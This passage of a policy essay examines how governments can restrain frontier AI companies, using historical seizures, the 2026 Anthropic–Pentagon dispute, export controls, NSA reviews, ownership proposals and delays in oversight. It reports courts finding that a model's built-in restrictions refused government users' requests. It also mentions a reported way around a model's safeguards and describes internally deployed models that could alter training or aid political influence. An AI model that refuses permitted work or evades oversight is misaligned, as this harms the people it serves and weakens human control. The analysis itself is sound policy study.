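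## What a government can do to an AI company, and what it has done

The United States has sometimes moved against private owners as fast as China moved against Jack Ma, mostly in wartime. It has taken over railroads, telephones, factories and all production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons). No owner resisted by force. The main obstacle was the law, especially when Congress had not agreed to the takeover.

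### Seizures from 1917 to 1952

By December 1917 war freight had jammed the eastern railroads so badly that ships sat in port waiting for coal. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the network under a 1916 law and put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. Congress promised the owners their average earnings from the three years before June 1917. McAdoo raised wages and ran competing lines as one system. The railroad unions wanted public ownership to continue, but Congress returned the railroads in March 1920, after the government had lost more than $1 billion on them.

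Postmaster General Albert Burleson ran the telephone and telegraph companies from August 1918 to July 1919. He had long wanted the government to own them permanently, but he raised rates while in charge, which made government ownership less popular.

During the Second World War, Sewell Avery, the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a retailer that sold clothes and farm tools, refused to obey a government order to extend a union contract. In April 1944 soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office to the street. The case is a precedent for a government removing the head of an AI company, which Ben Thompson predicts might happen.

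Congress went much further with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the only legal owner of fissile material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It banned patents on nuclear weapons and restricted information about them no matter who discovered it. A civilian commission took over from the army in January 1947, and companies such as General Electric ran its plants under contract. Congress allowed licensed private reactors in 1954 and private ownership of their fuel in 1964.

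The government's monopoly on nuclear weapons achieved its main purpose, since no American company has ever owned a nuclear bomb. But the government had paid to develop the bomb, so there were few private owners to compensate. It could also control the weapons by controlling scarce uranium and a few enormous factories. Frontier AI, by contrast, was paid for by private investors, and companies were selling it around the world before anyone in Washington seriously proposed government ownership.

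Presidents have less power when they act without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills just before a strike. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents this power and decided against it. Eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to order it. He returned the mills at once, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

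Judges still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. A president who seized an AI company under a new law would have a strong legal case, while one who acted alone would probably lose. Losing might matter less than it did for Truman in 1952, however, because officials who held an AI company for eight weeks could copy its models and keep the copies after returning the company.

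### The powers available in 2026

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other work. Anyone who willfully refuses faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The act originally allowed some seizures, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order that used another part of the act to make AI developers report their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No court has decided whether the act could force a company to supply an AI model without its usual restrictions. The company could argue that it does not sell such a product, and the government could reply that removing a contract term does not change the product.

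A government can also stop buying from a company and bar it from other suppliers' government work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains the main limits on one such power. Congress created the power in 2010 because it feared that an adversary might sabotage the military's information systems. Before excluding a supplier from sensitive systems, the secretary of defense must consult officials, find in writing that no milder measure would work, and notify Congress. The law does not let the secretary stop defense contractors from dealing with that supplier in their other business.

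Export controls can work faster, because the Commerce Department can write to a single company and require a license immediately, without consulting the public. But it is unclear whether foreigners' use of a model that stays on American servers counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

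Federal law does not require a license to release an AI model. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of models before release, using classified tests run by the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The order explicitly states that it is not intended to create a mandatory licensing system (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law will cover developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's yearly revenue. Illinois will require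 yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws resemble the inspections that Glaeser and Shleifer recommend for large companies, because both make it harder to hide a danger and do not rely on enormous fines. But the laws mainly require disclosure and give state officials little power to stop a model. They may not last either. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden some of them.

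Finally, the government could buy a company. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. Judging by its share price, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion in early December 2026, almost a third of what the federal government spends in a year. Congress could borrow that much, but the deal would be by far the most expensive purchase of a company in history, and Anthropic has several competitors.

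### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, soon renamed the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit and could not see how the military was using Claude.

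In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human supervision. He also thought existing law did not account for how much AI could be used to infer from the available data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

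Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

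Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The military and some other agencies had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

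The department had a stronger case than its behavior suggested. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander could not rely on a phone call to San Francisco in the middle of an operation. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argued that the department cannot plan properly if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

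Anthropic had a good answer to much of this, because the department could have switched suppliers. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the department used a rarely invoked security law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

### What the two courts decided

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government on 25 September.

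| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which supply-chain law was at issue? | The 2010 law | A 2018 law |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Did the law cover the risk? | No | Yes |
| What was the result? | Lin struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans | The other designation stayed in force |

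Lin found that the government had abandoned most of its original case. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company could not access a model once the military had installed it. The department and its contractors also tested each new model before using it. The government's only remaining claim was that officials could not trust Anthropic, and they based this largely on the company's criticism of them in the press. Lin accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers but called the wider measures "illegal and baseless."

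The D.C. Circuit's majority was more concerned with how Anthropic had built Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The majority feared that a heavily restricted model might shut down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had addressed one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

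Both concerns could be valid. A company may be unable to interfere with a model after delivery and still determine, through training, which orders the model will refuse. Hidden loyalties are dangerous for the same reason. The limits in this case were public, and nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had hidden others. But the majority's reasoning would let a government exclude a supplier merely because it found the supplier's model unpredictable, and any large AI model could be described that way.

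Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, and Biden appointed Lin. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November.

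Courts therefore limited how far the government could punish Anthropic, but they did not make the military buy from it. Lin's protection was broad and came fairly quickly because she had temporarily blocked the bans in the spring. The appeals court deferred much more to the government. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. A government that could point to an ongoing war would probably get similar deference if it took stronger measures against an AI company.

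### How much the blacklisting hurt

Anthropic said that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet its initial public offering on 19 November 2026 was the largest on record. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company raised about $81 billion and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. It might have been worth more without the dispute, but the government did not destroy it.

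One reason is that Lin blocked the most dangerous measure. If Hegseth's announcement had stood, it could have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic's computing power, to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The remaining ban takes away one customer and part of the business from that customer's contractors, which a company with buyers worldwide can survive. Anthropic's record valuation is therefore good evidence that a limited procurement ban cannot destroy a leading AI company, but weak evidence that such a company could survive everything the government might do.

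The government had also begun to need Anthropic again. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, started using Mythos about seven weeks after Hegseth called his break with Anthropic final. Officials were similarly divided in the Pentagon's dealings with AT&T, where some wanted the company's services and others wanted to restrain it.

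### How an export order switched off two models

In June the government took a much stronger measure. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that prohibited access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreigner anywhere without a license, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

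The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Outsiders could not easily check either account, because a full demonstration would have revealed how to get past the safeguards.

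The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Rozenshtein considered the order more plausible than the supply-chain designation, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests existing law may not cover such access.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (The Next Web). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government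 had also asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

This order is the best evidence for the state-prevails view of anything the government did to AI companies in 2026. A leading company shut down its two best models worldwide on a Friday evening because of a letter, before any court had considered whether the letter was legal. The company's executives, offices and customers were mostly within the government's reach, and defying the order could have brought criminal charges.

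The government had reason to end the ban quickly, because a long one could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. An order restricting a company is also easiest to enforce while the company needs the government's permission to make money. A company that only wanted to use its best model internally would have lost much less from a ban on foreign customers.

Just before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favoritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a clear procedure. Such a law would give the government firmer authority than it had in June, and a company better grounds to object if officials used it to retaliate.

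### The NSA's reported pause and secret reviews

A different kind of restriction, which grew out of months of private talks between the government and the companies, became public in December. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

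VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies had paused. Wheatley (2026) writes in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that they all had, beginning with Anthropic in October. But Wheatley also dates the order to about the start of December, so the article's timeline is unreliable. Wheatley relays a Reuters report that the NSA was considering tighter controls, under which researchers would need security clearances to continue and the agency would get the first look at any new way to break a code.

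The NSA disputed part of this account. In a statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), the agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports." It described its work with the companies as a defense against foreign spies. The statement did not directly address whether the NSA had asked for a pause on cryptography in particular.

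Clearances would be hard to enforce. Many of the researchers are foreigners, who might have to stop working on their own discoveries, and foreign companies could continue the same research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The Atomic Energy Act worked largely because nobody could make a bomb without uranium or plutonium, whereas a few people with enough computing power could rediscover a mathematical result.

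VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models." He does not name these models, which may include those restricted in June. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and praises it as smart and proactive. The NSA probably understands the most dangerous uses of these models better than any other agency. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October Trump had also chosen Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI.

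If VandeHei is right, the government has more control over AI companies than its published rules suggest, and voters cannot easily judge how it uses that control. A company whose model officials reject in secret may prefer a quiet compromise to a lawsuit, and a favored company may get easier treatment without anyone outside noticing. Those who hold the capture view and those who fear an overbearing government would both expect secrecy to make abuse more likely, although they disagree about who would commit it.

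### Proposals for public ownership

In June 2026 Trump suggested that AI companies give the public "pieces" of themselves, which he called "almost a partnership with the American public." His administration had already taken shares in more than 20 other companies, including the chipmaker Intel. According to reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), OpenAI offered the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion.

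Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. A public fund would then hold voting shares and half the seats on each company's board. The government could use those seats to block a decision, but it would need at least one other director's support to pass one.

Sanders argues that a handful of billionaires should not decide humanity's future, and that the public should share in the trillions of dollars AI may generate. Board seats also offer a check on private sovereign power, because directors can ask for internal documents and vote against a plan before the company carries it out. A regulator has to discover what the company is planning and then get it to obey.

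Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, object that taking half a company's shares without paying would probably violate the Fifth Amendment, even if Congress called it a tax. They argue that even a voluntary deal would not be on ordinary market terms, because the government also awards contracts, sets data center policy and enforces antitrust law. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, instead of leaving this to competition.

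Even people who share Sanders's goals worry that officials would go easy on companies that the government partly owned. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* gives the example of Norway, whose wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies but has not steered them toward environmental policies. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, since it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and separated the two jobs because the conflict had damaged public trust.

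Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes a small non-voting stake, held by an independent fund, with no exemption from antitrust or liability law. This would limit officials' opportunities to interfere with a model's outputs. Such a stake would share money but leave the owners in control of the company, so it would do almost nothing to stop the company from gaining sovereign power. Kalash acknowledges that companies might use a stake of 1 to 5% as "political insurance" against stricter rules, which may be why OpenAI offered one.

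A controlling stake would have the opposite problem. In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic could refuse to permit mass surveillance because the government did not control its board. If Hegseth's department had appointed half of the directors, it could have pressed for that permission in private, without a public refusal or a lawsuit. Public ownership could also give the exclusive access to advanced AI that Forethought's researchers fear to a president, who already has an army and police force that no company has.

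Supporters of public ownership can reply that the president need not control the shares. The Atomic Energy Act put nuclear weapons development under civilian commissioners confirmed by the Senate, and Congress created a powerful joint committee to oversee them. A similar law for AI could divide the government's shareholder votes among the president, Congress and independent trustees. This would be safer than giving them all to one department, though presidents have often gained influence over bodies that Congress meant to be independent.

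Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who wrote the essay about the senator's plan, propose that governments tax AI companies and build public models to compete with them. Switzerland has already built one, Apertus. A public model could make a government less dependent on a private supplier, as the Federal Reserve made the US government less dependent on J. P. Morgan. But Schneier and Sanders concede that Apertus does not seriously compete with the best private models on performance, so a government that needed those models would still have to get them from the companies.

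## Whether a government would notice and act in time

The June export order took Anthropic's two newest models off the market within hours, but only after officials had learned of a possible danger and decided to act. Governments have usually taken far longer to do both. They may also hesitate to restrict a company whose AI they use every day. A state much stronger than any company could therefore still act too late.

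### How long earlier checks took

Eight earlier cases suggest how long the delay can be. In the table, a firm's power became evident when an event occurred that an attentive official could hardly have missed. The first serious check is the first law, lawsuit or order that threatened this power. A check took effect when it began to place lasting limits on the firm.

| Case | Power evident | First serious check | Check took effect | Total years |
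|---|---|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | 1765, right to tax Bengal | 1773, Regulating Act | 1784, Board of Control | 19 |
| Second Bank | 1819, its credit squeeze worsened a panic | 1832, Jackson's veto | 1836, end of the charter | 17 |
| Railroads | 1871, first strict state rate law | 1887, Interstate Commerce Act | 1906, Hepburn Act | 35 |
| Standard Oil | 1880, about 90% of the industry | 1892, Ohio court order | 1911, breakup | 31 |
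| J. P. Morgan | 1907, rescue of the banks | 1913, Federal Reserve Act | 1914, reserve banks opened | 7 |
| AT&T | 1909, control of Western Union | 1913, first settlement | 1984, breakup | 75 |
| Google search | 2009, 80% of American searches | 2020, federal lawsuit | 2025, conduct rules (under appeal) | 16 |
| Alibaba | 2014, about 80% of Chinese online shopping | 2020, antitrust investigation | 2021, fine | 7 |

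Several of these dates are debatable. The Illinois law of 1871 was a check on the railroads, but much of their business crossed state lines, so the table lists it as evidence that lawmakers had noticed the problem. If AT&T's 1913 settlement was a sufficient check, the delay in that case was 4 years instead of 75. If only the end of the East India Company's rule counts as a check, the delay in that case was 93 years.

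The median delay is 18 years, and the median time to the first serious check is nearly 10 years. Governments often waited years before starting a trial, so quicker trials would have removed only part of the delay.

The sample leaves out private rulers whom nobody has yet restrained, such as Ivanishvili in Georgia, so it may make governments look more effective than they are. It may also make them look slower than they would be in an emergency, since most of the firms in it had no armed force.

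### A five-year lawsuit at the pace of AI

A government facing an AI company might have less time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the evaluation group METR, estimated that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. On this trend, a delay of m months multiplies the time horizon by

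2^(m/3.6).

Chinese regulators took 3.5 months to investigate and fine Alibaba, or about one doubling of the time horizon. The EU's 13-month case against Apple would span between three and four doublings. A five-year lawsuit, like the one over Google search, would span about 17, and the time horizon would grow roughly 100,000-fold. Public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's harder tasks by November 2026. After 17 more doublings, they could complete tasks that would take one person about 1,400 years of full-time work.

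That number illustrates how slow a lawsuit is and is not a forecast. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so it had doubled fewer than five times since then, and shortages of chips or electricity could slow the trend long before another 17 doublings. METR's tasks also consist largely of software work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results where models needed judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Gaining power over a country would require a great deal of judgment.

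Models may also perform worse in AI companies' internal use than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap of that size would set the trend back by only about a year and a half, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

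The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error could make the time horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. One untested bias is that METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, in which case the true doubling time could be different. But even if time horizons doubled only once a year, they would grow 32-fold during a five-year lawsuit.

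More capable AI gives a company power over the government only if the government and rival companies fall behind. If they all had equally good models, 17 doublings could leave the balance of power between them unchanged.

Emergency powers work faster than lawsuits mainly because, like the Hepburn Act, they require the company to obey an order first and then persuade a judge to lift it. Stopping a product is also simpler than reorganizing an industry.

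But such orders rarely last. The June export controls ended after 18 days, and Truman held the steel mills for eight weeks. An order can give Congress time to pass a law, but officials must first know there is something to stop.

### Models that only the company uses

Officials may not know about a new model, because a company can use it for months without releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this "internal deployment" and reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and finished Voice Engine, which copies people's voices, more than a year before presenting it publicly. At the current rate measured by METR, AI models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, more than triples in six months.

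Companies may keep future models to themselves for longer. Stix and colleagues argue that a company could eventually gain more by using its best model to speed up its own research than by selling access to it, and selling access would also help competitors. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, has said a safe superintelligence will be its only product, so it may never release anything weaker.

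The public version of a model is a poor guide to the internal one. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply even with harmful requests. An internal model might also be able to use the company's computing power, read its secret code, or change the software that trains the next model. Stix and colleagues had no public evidence about which of these permissions companies grant, so this part of their argument is about what could happen. A safety test might not reveal the use that matters most here, because an executive could ask a safe model which officials to win over and how to defeat a bill.

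Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use. California's later safety law explicitly requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments, by default every three months. But the companies write the summaries themselves, and the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a company would not have to report a secret model just because it was using the model to gain influence over the government. The EU requires developers to notify it within two weeks of a model passing a computing threshold, though lawyers disagree about whether this covers a model used only inside the company.

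Government testers in the United States and Britain can examine whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how easily someone can get around its safeguards. They mostly rely on companies to volunteer access. The testers see the version that the company provides and usually cannot see who is using other versions, or for what. The NSA's secret reviews may go further, but officials learned about the companies' progress on encryption from the companies themselves.

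In October 2026, METR was given unusually high access to Anthropic to study how much AI had sped up the company's own research. Its main finding, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate reason, which was to avoid helping other developers, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check much of the case for the conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a government could see all of it and still be unsure how close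 a company was to a dangerous lead.

Frontier models need large data centers, so officials can roughly estimate a company's computing power from chip sales and electricity use, without the company's help. Those figures reveal less about how the company uses that computing power. If it moved half its chips from serving customers to internal research, its electricity use might hardly change.

A large project is hard to hide from all of a company's employees, so some would know about such a move. Even with California's protections for those who report dangers, companies can deter employees from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticized the company, and it dropped the terms only after journalists revealed them. Automation could weaken this check further. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI systems replaced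 government employees, those systems might have no good way to report wrongdoing. The same would be true of AI systems that replaced a company's employees.

Public alarm can also force politicians to act, as Culpepper found in disputes over corporate control. Such alarm usually follows something people can see, such as the bank runs of 1907. If a company became more capable in private, the public might see nothing alarming until the company used its advantage.

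### Starlink in Ukraine

A government that notices a problem may still be afraid to act if it relies on the company responsible. Ukraine has relied on Musk's Starlink satellite service throughout its war with Russia. Some of what happened is well documented, and some is still disputed.

Ukraine asked Musk for help two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, and he activated Starlink there within hours. Ukrainian troops came to depend on it for communications, drones and artillery. That October, Musk said SpaceX could not pay for the service indefinitely, and in 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for it. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had limited Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. Musk has acknowledged refusing to extend coverage to Crimea. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage there,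 but later corrected this.

In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious incident. Three unnamed people said that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav during a Ukrainian offensive, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. RBC-Ukraine reported that employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units had trouble aiming, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). SpaceX called Reuters' account inaccurate. All three articles rely on the Reuters report, so they do not corroborate one another.

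Blann and Morton (2026), in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, report that speed limits on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, disrupted Ukraine's front-line operations for more than a week in October 2026. Commanders reported losing drones. Full service had returned by 24 October, but it was unclear who had imposed the limits, so Ukraine could not be sure whether to complain to SpaceX or to the US government. Zoria (2026), in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, reports that Musk first said the US government decides such limits. He then wrote that SpaceX had "simply enforced our terms" to close a gap that he said Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes.

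Other governments have been paying for alternatives. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's IRIS² Starlink rival moves to deployment*, reports that the EU approved full deployment of its own network, IRIS², in August 2026, with 348 satellites, including 66 added for defense. Canada has backed the satellite company Telesat with a contract worth 2.3 billion Canadian dollars, and its network could also serve as a backup for Ukraine, according to Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup*. But even rich governments may need eight years to replace a service that a company can restrict in a day. The European Commission first proposed IRIS² in February 2022, just before the invasion, and planned full service for about 2030.

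The United States has more power over SpaceX than Ukraine does, but it also depends on the company. When Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts in June 2025, Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, but withdrew that threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

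### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has found it much easier to replace an AI model. In September 2026, its technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that about 90% of the work had moved from Claude to other models. Maven, the military's system for analyzing intelligence, had switched months earlier. In October, the Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was part of several systems.

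The process took a little over seven months, or about two of METR's doublings. It was this quick because other companies already had suitable models. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals also began calling small AI firms.

Michael said that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, but he was a party to the dispute. Another official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, and blamed the military's platform, which did not allow users to build AI agents. Officials may therefore have access to excellent models and still get much less out of them than a company does.

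The number of suppliers can overstate the government's independence. The Pentagon abandoned a plan to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft alone, and since 2022 it has used Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Several AI companies rent computing power from the same firms, so an agency that changes models may still depend on the same data centers. Musk controls both SpaceX and xAI, so the Pentagon came to depend more on him when it replaced Anthropic. Civilian agencies have also had a strong incentive to adopt private AI. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's use of their chatbots for $1.

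Competition protects the government only while several companies have models that are good enough. Hadshar expects a company with a large lead would probably become one of the government's only suppliers. The government could still threaten to cut off that company's chips or electricity. But if the government's own intelligence work ran in the same data centers, doing so would shut down that work too.

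### Signs of a change in control

Outsiders can observe some signs of whether a government is keeping its ability to act:

| What to watch | Keeping the ability to act | Losing it | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to replace a main AI supplier | Months | Years, or officials stop trying | Seven months for Claude |
| Suppliers able to do the hardest government work | Several, using separate data centers | One or two | Several, with shared data centers |
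| First government test of a new model | Before the company uses it widely | After months of internal use, or never | Mostly voluntary |
| Orders against a supplier | Agencies follow them | Agencies need exemptions | Military replaced Claude, but the NSA used Mythos |
| Employees who warn officials | They keep their jobs | They lose their jobs or shares | Some legal protection in California |

Exemptions are probably the most informative sign, because they show which services officials think they cannot do without. One exemption for an unusually capable model, such as the NSA's use of Mythos, does not mean the government has lost control, but it would be worrying if agencies kept exempting the same company.

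Regulators could get an earlier warning by tracking what share of its computing power a company reserves for itself. A sharp rise might mean the company had a model it valued more for its own use than for sale. Regulators could require companies to report this share without asking to see any model or trade secret.
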